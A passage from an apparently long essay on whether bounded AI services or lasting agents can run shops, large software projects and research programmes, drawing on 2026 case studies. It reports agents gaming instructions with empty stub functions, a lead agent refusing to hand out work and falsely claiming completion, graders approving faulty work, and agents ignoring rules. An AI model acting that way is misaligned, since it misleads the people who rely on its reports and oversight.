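Andon Labs has also given an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full operating authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is encouraging but covers only the first two weeks, when novelty could account for much of the business.

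### Better models or better procedures?

People who expect lasting single agents to succeed can cite the simulations. Vending-Bench 2 gives every model the same job, and the best score rose from about $8,000 to $11,182 within months. In YC-Bench, some models reached $1 million and others went bankrupt with identical tools and rules. If results depended mainly on the harness, the differences between models should be smaller. The agents of 2026 also complete a simulated year of business that most 2025 agents would have abandoned by midyear.

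Project Vend gives more support to procedures and records. The checks Anthropic required, the visible purchase costs and the division between food and clothing resemble what an ordinary company does, and none requires an agent with a longer memory or a stronger goal. Adding a second agent to keep the first focused on profit, which is closer to adding a lasting goal, helped least. But over the same period the models improved, customers grew tired of trying to trick the agents, and Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up. Nobody ran the new models under the old procedures for a comparable period.

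The two readings also differ less than they seem to, because none of these agents remembered its whole business. An agent in YC-Bench works from 20 turns and a page of notes, so it resembles a chain of short, overlapping episodes. Its success is evidence that an agent can use notes to run a company for a year, but not that human-directed planning works, since one model made every decision and no person revised the plan. The simulations have tested agents with poor memory and full authority, whereas Drexler proposes keeping good records and leaving authority with people.

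Backlund has said that Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks but may lack something more strategic. If he is right, someone would still have to supply the strategic part even if the work were divided into tasks.

### A year of shop management as bounded tasks

Suppose the owner of a small gift shop wants AI services to run it for a year without putting any one agent in charge. The routine work is easy to divide among the services.

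| Task | How often | End point | Checker or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile the till, bank account and deliveries | Every night | Every difference explained or listed | A program compares the totals, and the owner sees any gap over $50 |
| Reorder stock | Every week | An order of up to $1,500 | No category may exceed eight weeks of sales |
| Schedule staff | Every week | A rota that covers all opening hours | A program looks for gaps, and the staff confirm their shifts |
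| Review prices | Every month | A new price list | A program rejects any price too close to cost |
| Review the business | Every quarter | A cash forecast and three options for the next quarter | An accountant checks the figures, and the owner chooses |

The year takes 485 episodes, none of which needs to last more than a few hours. The rota check might have caught the scheduling mistakes that closed Andon Market. The nightly reconciliation starts from the deliveries that arrived, so a wrong belief about one order is less likely to lead an agent to conclude that the business has failed.

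Candles are a harder case. Suppose the shop sells six a week, and each Monday the reordering service finds an attractive new scent and buys 24. Each order looks sensible on its own, but after 13 weeks the shop has bought 312 candles, sold 78 and has 234 left, enough for another 39 weeks. The eight-week limit allows 48 candles, so it would stop the third order, but only if someone has set the system to count all scents as one category. If each scent is its own category, every new one starts with no stock and the limit never applies. A lasting agent might notice the excess stock without such a rule, although Luna, which was a lasting agent, kept buying candles.

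Other decisions don't belong to any task in the table:

- Whether the shop should exist. The quarterly review can forecast when the money will run out, but the owner has to decide whether to add more, sell something else or try to get out of the lease.
- Whether to dismiss someone. A service can compile attendance records, but a human manager should hear the employee's side and answer for the decision.
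- What the shop won't do for money. The owner decides that nobody may invent a rival quote to get a better price, and a checker that reads outgoing emails can enforce it.
- Who may change the rules. A message announcing that the board has suspended the price limits should have no effect until the owner confirms it in person.
- When to interrupt the schedule. If the council closes the street in week five, the quarterly review is eight weeks away, and the weekly services will see only falling sales and order less. The shop assistant, who can see the barriers, needs a way to call an early review.

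Most of these are choices that Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep. They would take the owner perhaps a few days a quarter, more in a bad year. The street closure is different because the owner can't schedule it. Someone or something has to keep watching for events that no task covers. In this shop, an assistant hired to serve customers does that. An online shop has no such assistant, so its owner would have to add a vague daily task to look for anything unusual, and it would be hard to say what counts as finishing it.

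## Long software projects carried out by AI agents

Bounded AI services are better suited to software than to shopkeeping, because a program can test many pieces of the work within minutes. AI agents have built software that would take a human team months or years, and they did much of the work in short episodes. Nearly all accounts of these projects come from companies that sell the agents or the models behind them, so they probably describe the projects that went best.

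### A new start for every feature

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for work too long for one context window, such as building a copy of Anthropic's chat website. When developers simply ran a model in a loop, it tended to fail in two ways. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once, ran out of context, and left the next episode a half-built feature without notes. Later in the project, it sometimes found that part of the website already worked and declared the job done.

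The harness therefore gives the first episode a different job from all the others. A run might go like this:

1. The first episode expands a one-sentence request into a list of over 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and marks them all as failing. It also writes a script that starts the website, opens a progress log and saves the files in git, a program that records every change to the code.
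2. The second episode starts with no memory of the first. It reads the log and the git history, then picks one failing feature, such as a button that opens a new chat.
3. It builds the button, opens the website in a browser and clicks it. It checks that an empty conversation appears and that the sidebar lists it.
4. It changes the feature's mark to passing, saves the code, adds a note to the log and shuts down.
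5. The third episode reads the same files and picks another failing feature.

The routine for the later episodes comes from *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, an online summary of Anthropic's engineering posts. It adds that agents may edit only the marks showing whether each feature passes, so an agent can't finish the project early by deleting a feature from the list. An agent could still mark a broken feature as passing.

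In this arrangement, the list records the project's aim, and the routine requires the agent to read the log at the start of every episode. The agents in the vending-machine simulation could also write notes, but nothing required them to reread those notes.

Newer models have made some of this structure unnecessary. In a later post, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summarising the conversation and letting the same agent continue didn't prevent this, but starting a new agent with a written hand-off did. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic dropped the restarts and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic summaries. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into single features, and the agent worked coherently for over two hours on a music-production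 program.

That fits Shah's prediction that integrated systems take over a given task as models improve. But the run took only about four hours, and it still used one agent to plan the program and another to test it. The author kept the separate tester because agents tended to rate their own mediocre work too highly. At first the tester was also too lenient. It found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work, so the author had to rewrite its instructions several times.

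In an earlier comparison, a single agent and a team of three agents each built a program for making video games. Games made with the team's program were playable, but those made with the single agent's program didn't respond to the controls. Each arrangement was tried only once, and the team cost over 20 times as much, so the extra computing could explain the difference just as well as the division of roles could.

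### Four larger projects

Four other projects were much bigger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini) describes how agents wrote a compiler for the language C. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin) reports on experiments at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, including one in which agents built a web browser from scratch. *Harness engineering* (Ryan Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI software product for which agents wrote all the code.

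| | Bun | C compiler | Web browser | OpenAI's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by | Sumner, Bun's creator, who works at Anthropic | Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic | Lin, of Cursor | Lopopolo, of OpenAI |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | About 1 million lines |
| Duration | 11 days | Two weeks | About a week | Five months |
| Agents | About 64 at the peak | 16, over nearly 2,000 sessions | Hundreds at once | Many separate runs, some longer than six hours |
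| People's part | One engineer chose the method, watched the agents and changed their instructions | One researcher wrote the prompt and built the tests | Staff wrote the instructions and revised them between runs | Three engineers, later seven, chose the work and set the rules |
| Checker | Bun's existing tests, the Rust compiler and two AI reviewers for each change | Test suites, and comparison with GCC, an established compiler | A judge agent, which Cursor later removed | Automated tests, AI reviewers and users |
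| Result | In daily use, after 19 known new faults that the team has fixed | Compiles the Linux kernel, but can't yet replace an ordinary compiler | Displays web pages, with visible faults | Hundreds of users inside OpenAI |

### Translating Bun

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. That is roughly 6,000 hours of work, far more than any task in METR's suite. He completed the translation by dividing it into pieces that agents could finish and other programs could check.

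1. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents went through the code and recorded how long the program needs each piece of data in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. They then translated all 1,448 files, which averaged about 370 lines. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections.
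4. None of the code worked yet. Once the agents had sorted out how its parts depended on each other, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became a list of jobs for 64 agents.
5. When the program ran, the agents worked through its failing tests. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.
6. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and accepted the new version.

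About 50 scripts, which Sumner calls workflows, ran the agents through these loops. The reviewing agents used the same model as the writing agents, but each saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that new code, which had compiled cleanly and looked plausible, released memory while another library was still using it.

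Sumner revised the procedure whenever it went wrong. Agents began undoing each other's unsaved work within about two minutes of starting on the full set of files, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying them. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours. The agents did nearly all the programming, but it was a person who noticed that the empty functions met the instruction without being useful.

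The tests were unusually strong. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. On one platform alone, over 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Even so, 19 known faults got through. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one feature worked for developers but failed in the version that users receive, because Rust leaves a certain kind of check out of that version, along with any instruction inside it. Zig runs the instruction in every version.

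Another fault looks like a failed hand-off. An agent had put in a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048, with a comment that a later phase should supply the proper number, but no later phase did. The mistake cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. The project record contained the information, but nobody had assigned the task of acting on it.

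Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June. Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy on his computer. The new version is therefore in wide use, though most of what is known about its quality still comes from Sumner.

### A compiler without a manager

The 16 agents that wrote Carlini's compiler had no orchestrator. Each worked in its own copy of the project, inside a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. In each new session, the agent read the notes from earlier sessions, then claimed a task by creating a file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, git made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its code with the other agents' code and deleted the file. If all 16 agents ran without a break for two weeks, the average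 session lasted less than three hours.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He found that the checker had to be nearly perfect, because agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. He also had to keep its output short so that it didn't fill an agent's context with useless text. Because agents would spend hours running the full set of tests, he had to add a quick option that ran only a sample.

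Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single enormous test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC to create smaller tests. His program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested the kernel again, until it narrowed down the fault. Different agents could then look for faults in different files. This is much like adding a click to each dial of Simon's safe. The method was possible only because a working compiler already existed.

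The finished compiler passes 99% of most test suites and can build several well-known programs. But the code it produces is slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The compiler also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations and mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

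Success also depends on the model's ability, even when the harness is good and no session lasts very long. Carlini gave the same project to several generations of Claude. Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 could produce one that compiled such programs.

### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor's staff also began with agents of equal rank, but got a worse result. The agents coordinated through a single shared file, which they had to lock before changing it. They often failed to release the lock, and 20 agents did about as much work as one to three. Even without locks, they chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser. Carlini's agents may have done better because their tests supplied a list of specific failures, or because each task had its own lock. They also used a different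 model, so the two cases don't show whether a large project needs an orchestrator.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes what Cursor tried next. One version had a planner, a lead agent that carried out the plan, workers, and a judge that decided whether to start another round. This version was too rigid because the plan was made in advance and couldn't account for problems that workers found later. Another version gave the lead agent almost every job, including planning, reviewing and merging code. The lead agent began to pause at random, refuse to hand out work and announce that it had finished when it hadn't.

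The final design separates the roles again:

- A root planner is responsible for everything in the user's instructions. It writes no code.
- When part of the project is large enough, the root planner creates another planner for that part, which can create further planners.
- Workers each do one task on their own copy of the code. They know nothing about the rest of the project and don't talk to each other.
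- A finished worker sends its planner a note about what it did, where it departed from the task and what worries it found.

The root planner comes closest to a lasting orchestrator in any of the four projects. It keeps planning as notes arrive, and it summarises its own history when its context fills up. But people wrote the instructions that set its aim, and Lin reports that agents follow such instructions to the end even when they are bad. For example, an early instruction to implement published browser standards led agents to pursue obscure, rarely used features.

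The system ran for a week without anyone stepping in. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers had mostly succeeded in keeping agents on task for days. But Lin says the system still needed periodic fresh starts to prevent drift.

Cursor also chose to accept some errors. When it required every change to be perfect, one small mistake could stop the whole system while dozens of agents tried to fix it. When it let mistakes through, other agents soon repaired them, and the number of errors stayed small and steady. The earlier calculation with 250 pieces left out such repairs.

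The browser works, but not well enough to use. In comments reprinted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison mentions a garbled name on a tab and a huge plus sign floating beside a button on Google's home page. Cursor never intended the browser for outside users. The company got further with its existing code editor. Over three weeks, agents moved the editor's interface from one software framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automated tests, though Lin said it still needed careful review.

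### Where the aim came from

In each of these projects, people or earlier work had already defined much of the goal. Bun's agents had a complete working program to copy. Sumner wanted the new version to behave like the old one, and the existing tests specified that behavior. The compiler's agents had an existing language to implement, test suites, and GCC as a reference for the right answer in doubtful cases. The browser's agents had published standards, which specify how a page should look but not which features to build first.

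The results are roughly in the same order. The Bun translation went into production, the compiler passes its tests but can't replace GCC, and the browser remains a research project. That pattern would make sense if strong checkers made long projects possible. But Sumner also used a much newer model than Carlini or Lin, and spent about $165,000 compared with Carlini's $20,000. Nobody has run the browser project with the newer model, so the checkers may matter less than the order suggests.

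OpenAI's product is the exception, because no older program or standard defined it. The engineers decided what to build, turned users' comments into requirements and judged the outcome. They wrote no code and didn't have to review the agents' changes. This is close to Drexler's human-directed planning. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

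The project also took a great deal of work on its record. The team first put all its guidance in one large file, which used up context, went out of date and left agents unable to tell which rules still applied. The team replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to other documents, including current plans and a log of past decisions. Programs check that the documents are consistent, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code. If people agreed on a design in a chat but didn't add it to the record, the next agent couldn't know about it. Naur would have expected reliance on a written record to fail eventually, and five months may be too short to tell.

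### Code that has to keep changing

Unlike translating a program or following a standard, software development usually involves a continuing series of requests that nobody planned for. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such requests, using 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. An agent writes a program for the first stage of a problem, then has to extend its own code for each later stage without knowing what will come next.

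One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds two other languages, the third adds searches based on code structure, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the tool in stage one will have to rewrite most of it later.

An agent starts each stage with only the code, not the earlier conversation. None of the 15 agents completed every stage of any problem. The best, built on GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of stages. To fully pass a stage, an agent must also pass every test from the earlier stages, so one early mistake can make it fail all the later ones. When only the new tests are counted, the same agent passed 28.1% of stages. Across all agents, the share of stages in which the main new features worked fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end.

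The researchers also measured whether the code became harder to work with. They weighted each function by the number of independent paths through it multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Their measure of erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and two with five paths and 25 lines each. The first weighs 20 × 10 = 200 and the others 5 × 5 = 25 each, so erosion is 200/250, or 80%.

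Erosion increased in 77% of the runs, because agents kept adding special cases to functions that were already complicated. The agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written programs from public collections, which got worse less often and by smaller amounts. Agents told to write cleaner code started with better code, but it then deteriorated just as fast.

These results look much worse than Sumner's, partly because the agents had far less help. They couldn't see the tests, no reviewer checked their work, and their instructions were only to solve the problem. The newest models in the study were also older than the one that translated Bun. The study shows what happens when agents keep extending software without a strong checker. It did not test whether fresh episodes cause the damage, because it had no comparison agents that kept their memory between stages.

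OpenAI's team had the same trouble with its product. Agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they wrote down their standards as rules and set agents to look for violations regularly. Most of the resulting repairs take a person less than a minute to review. If that continues to work, bounded services may be able to repair erosion as routine maintenance, as long as someone can state what good code looks like.

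### Who still reads the code

As agents write more code, people have trouble keeping up with reviewing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

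The researchers studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using the tools, then kept growing with practice. The company came close to its target in the tenth month, and by then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

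The number of pull requests for each reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without a comment. Yet the share of changes that the company had to undo or repair did not rise. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough, but erosion of the kind that Orlanski and colleagues measured could build up for a long time before anyone had to undo a change.

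The study covers one company that was keen on AI and did not limit its use, and the company's developers chose when to start using it. Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that larger and more numerous changes tire reviewers, and that some reviews become shallow or don't happen. Developers also said that AI reviewers helped them work faster and decide where to look.

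This partly supports Ngo's worry that people may keep the formal power to approve work without really using it. The worry is practical, because long-running agents have sometimes acted outside their instructions. Still, people can direct a project without reading all of its code. OpenAI's engineers stopped reading most of it but still decided what the product should do.

### Direction over several years

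The four projects are good evidence that agents can carry out long building projects in episodes when a strong checker exists. They provide much less evidence about whether agents can keep a program's design sound for years. People had developed Bun's design over five years, and Sumner kept it so that his team would still understand the code. Chris Lattner, who has created several programming languages, drew a similar distinction when he reviewed Carlini's compiler. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises Lattner's view that design and long-term care of a program matter more as AI automates the writing of code.

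Cursor's browser needed a change of direction because the agents had settled on a design for a simple version that could never have grown into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions. In a later run with better instructions, the agents reorganised the whole program. The code was badly broken for several days, but they got it working again. The agents could therefore carry out a major redesign, though people had first seen what was wrong with the earlier results and rewritten the instructions.

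Lopopolo says his team doesn't yet know how well the design of a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years. These projects don't show that a lasting agent would do better, since none of them kept one in charge for more than a few weeks.

He and colleagues have some evidence from older software. Part of their company's code dates from 2012, and the gains from AI were mostly in newer codebases and barely visible in the old ones. They don't establish why. The old code may depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, as Naur's account would suggest, or it may be harder for the tools to handle. If missing knowledge is the reason, a unified agent that took over the code today would have no advantage over a fresh episode, because neither would have been present when those decisions were made.

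## Research programmes carried out with AI

Researchers often don't know what they will be working on in two years, because each result affects which question is worth asking next. This makes a research programme a harder case for human-directed planning than a software project, where people usually start with at least a rough idea of what the finished program should do.

AI systems now contribute to research at three scales, and their success at one is weak evidence that they will succeed at the others. Suppose a laboratory wants to know why chatbots flatter their users.

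- A research task comes with definite instructions. A researcher might ask an agent to retrain a small model on 2,000 examples and measure how often it still agrees with false statements.
- A study starts from a question, such as whether the retraining reduces flattery in general or only teaches the model to pass the test. Whoever does the study has to choose the experiments and work out what they show.
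- A programme chooses its next question from its results. If the retrained model stops flattering people but becomes rude, the laboratory has to decide whether to study the rudeness, try another method or drop the subject.

### Research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

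The agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't distinguish between correcting an agent's mistake, which makes up for a weakness, and asking for something different after seeing an early result, which is much how Drexler intends people to direct the work.

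OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths. Ramez Naam reads the company's 80% time horizon on real research tasks as flat. Both could be right. If success on six-hour tasks rose from 30% to 50% while success on one-hour tasks stayed just under 80%, agents would be more useful, but the longest task they could do with 80% reliability would be no longer than before.

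Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning. That is weak evidence about who decides, because choosing between two projects takes far fewer words than programming either of them. More directly, the company reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Anthropic published a related measure later the same month. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a person. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, "collaboration" (AL3) means Claude does large pieces of work under close human direction. Claude "leads" (AL4) if it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role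 in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, describes how Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. If the grader tends to overstate Claude's contribution, 26% is too high. A constant bias would not easily explain such a large rise, but outsiders can't check the grades against Anthropic's internal records.

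At this level of supervision, a person doesn't watch each step. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. These are safety checks, and the researcher who asked for the work may still examine the result closely.

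The index also counts tasks without measuring who chose them, so Claude could lead every task in the company while people still chose all of the company's research questions. At AL5, a system would have to identify a problem and decide what work the problem required. Claude did not reach that level in any of the work Anthropic measured.

### Two studies that their authors rejected

Agents are much less successful when they have to run a study. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with what they call shadow evaluations:

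1. They found two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables meets data unlike the data it was built for.
2. The papers' authors wrote down the central question for the agent, without hinting at promising approaches.
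3. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 to spend on its own model, paid access to specialised processors, the open web and a set of AI reviewers.
4. The authors of the original papers graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

Because the questions were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The graders had also spent months on the same problems, so they could judge the work in more detail than an ordinary reviewer.

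The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, the extension and a request for clearer writing. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but they gave the finished papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

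The agents gave up good ideas too early. The agent studying tables tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

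Neither agent seriously reconsidered its approach afterwards, although its own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. Both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. Each had spent less than half of its model budget when it stopped.

This looks like the late failure in Drexler's drug programme, where every task may go well while the project heads in the wrong direction. The agents could have started helpers with no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely used them to start over. Under human-directed planning, a committee would have received the same series of rejections and could have changed the question or ended the project. But the AI reviewers might not be reliable enough to guide a committee. Both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

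A software fault forced the harness to restart one agent 14 times and the other five times, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures in both runs and don't think the restarts affected the results much. This is weak evidence about whether continuity matters, because there were only two runs and they addressed different questions. But the main problems were poor choices of data and poor reasoning from results, which a longer memory wouldn't obviously have fixed.

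Memory may have mattered more for following instructions. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length at first but later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. Kirgis and colleagues think the rules lost their effect as the harness compressed the agents' context. Running the project as daily episodes, with the agent rereading the rules each morning, might avoid this.

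To see whether the model or harness had caused the problems, the researchers repeated the study on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a better dataset but had most of the same problems. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little money to test its best idea properly.

The evidence is still thin. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Some core team members are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team plans to repeat the work on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

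### When a score replaces judgement

The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small language models, including flattery, deception and giving in to requests for harmful help. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. An agent went through the following loop for up to 48 hours:

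1. It starts a fresh session and reads a briefing, a survey of earlier research, a file recording what it has tried, and a leaderboard of all five agents' results.
2. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper, before anyone knows whether the method works.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by using test data.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
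5. A separate program scores the result and posts it, with the code, where the other agents can read it.

The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. If a model resists pressure to lie in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed 30 points of a 60-point gap, which gives a result of 0.5. Each fault has three to five tests, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the results. Results of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.27. If any result is zero, the mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest test.

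For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't see a result and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts.

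In another comparison, agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so on these problems people added little by choosing the method. But people had already decided which faults mattered and which tests would measure them. When the agents had only one test score to improve, their methods didn't generalise beyond that test.

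This work falls between a task and a study, because the agents used earlier results to choose each new attempt but were not asked whether the question was worth pursuing. They worked in bounded episodes linked by a record. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's results, the share of the gap that the agents closed for flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though the researchers ran each version only once.

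Unlike the agents whose papers failed, these agents had fresh sessions, but they also had a score, a narrower question and quick experiments, any of which could explain the difference. A fairer comparison would be to give one of the unpublished NeurIPS questions to agents with fresh sessions and a shared record, but no score.

### Research with a shared record

Some systems are designed for research that continues beyond one study. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google built on its ordinary Gemini models, with no special training. The paper illustrates the system with a version of the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. In this version the shape must get round both left and right turns, and a mathematician wants to prove an upper limit on its area.

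1. The mathematician uploads a recent paper and describes the aim. A project coordinator, which is the orchestrator in this system, asks which version of the problem to study and what sort of limit would count as success.
2. The coordinator drafts a research question and a list of goals. The mathematician changes the wording and approves them, and only then does the work begin.
3. The coordinator opens a workstream for each goal, with its own lower-level coordinator. One workstream finds the methods that earlier proofs used.
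4. Another designs a computer search. It asks one agent to prove that the search would give a valid limit, and another to write and test the code.
5. When the code is ready, a third workstream takes it from the shared files and runs the search on many machines.
6. The agents write their findings into a working paper, with notes in the margin showing where each claim came from and which steps reviewers still dispute.

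The mathematician can redirect the work at any time, and the coordinator asks for help when the agents get stuck. If a workstream fails, the system keeps a permanent record of the attempt, so later episodes can avoid repeating it.

The coordinator may stay involved for weeks, but it works toward goals that the mathematician approved and can change. The mathematician also decides whether a result is interesting. This resembles the middle position described at the start, with a continuing orchestrator under human direction. Zheng and colleagues report that in early tests the system helped mathematicians solve open problems, find new directions and discover papers they had overlooked.

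*MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a similar system that gives the user more detailed control. Its agents suggest several strategies for a proof, and the mathematician edits, merges or discards them before choosing one to develop. The agents can then prove individual steps automatically.

Kosmos, a system for analysing scientific data, lets AI direct more of the research. A scientist supplies an objective and a dataset (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). In each cycle, the system runs up to ten analyses and literature searches and adds summaries to a shared, structured record called a world model. It then uses this record to choose the next cycle's tasks. Kosmos works for up to 12 hours at a time and uses about 200 separate agent runs, which together read around 1,500 papers.

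Kosmos chooses its next question based on its earlier results, but only within an objective that a person has set. Scientists who worked with it estimated that a full run was equivalent to about six months of their own research. An estimate based on the number of papers it read and analyses it completed gives about four months.

It is least accurate when combining findings into an interpretation, which is the work a research programme most needs. Independent experts checked 102 statements from three reports and found that 85.5% of those based on data analysis were accurate, compared with 57.9% of those that combined findings into an interpretation. If the next question depends on two such interpretations, and their errors are independent, both will be right only about a third of the time.

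Kosmos also can't collect new evidence. In one run it analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and concluded, as the original scientists had, that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It tried to rule out that the brains were also making new ones, but the data showed only how much of each chemical was present, not how fast cells were producing it. Settling the point would take another experiment, and a person would have to decide whether that was worth the time and money.

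Mitchener and colleagues describe Google's AI co-scientist as generating hypotheses through repeated cycles of reasoning, without performing or analysing experiments. People therefore still have to decide which hypotheses to test and arrange for a laboratory to test them.

### Why people still set the direction

In the research systems of 2026, people and AI divide the work much as they do in Drexler's picture of biomedical research. But people may be choosing the questions only because AI is still bad at choosing them, in which case the resemblance will disappear as models improve.

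Google's mathematics system gives some support to both explanations. Zheng and colleagues designed it to fit lasting features of mathematicians' work and to allow for AI's current strengths and weaknesses.

| What people do | Where it appears | Whom Drexler gives it to | Likely reason people do it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue an agent during a task | Tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI | AI services, with monitors | AI's weakness |
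| Notice that an approach has failed | What the agents of Kirgis and colleagues didn't do | AI critics report it, and people decide | AI's weakness |
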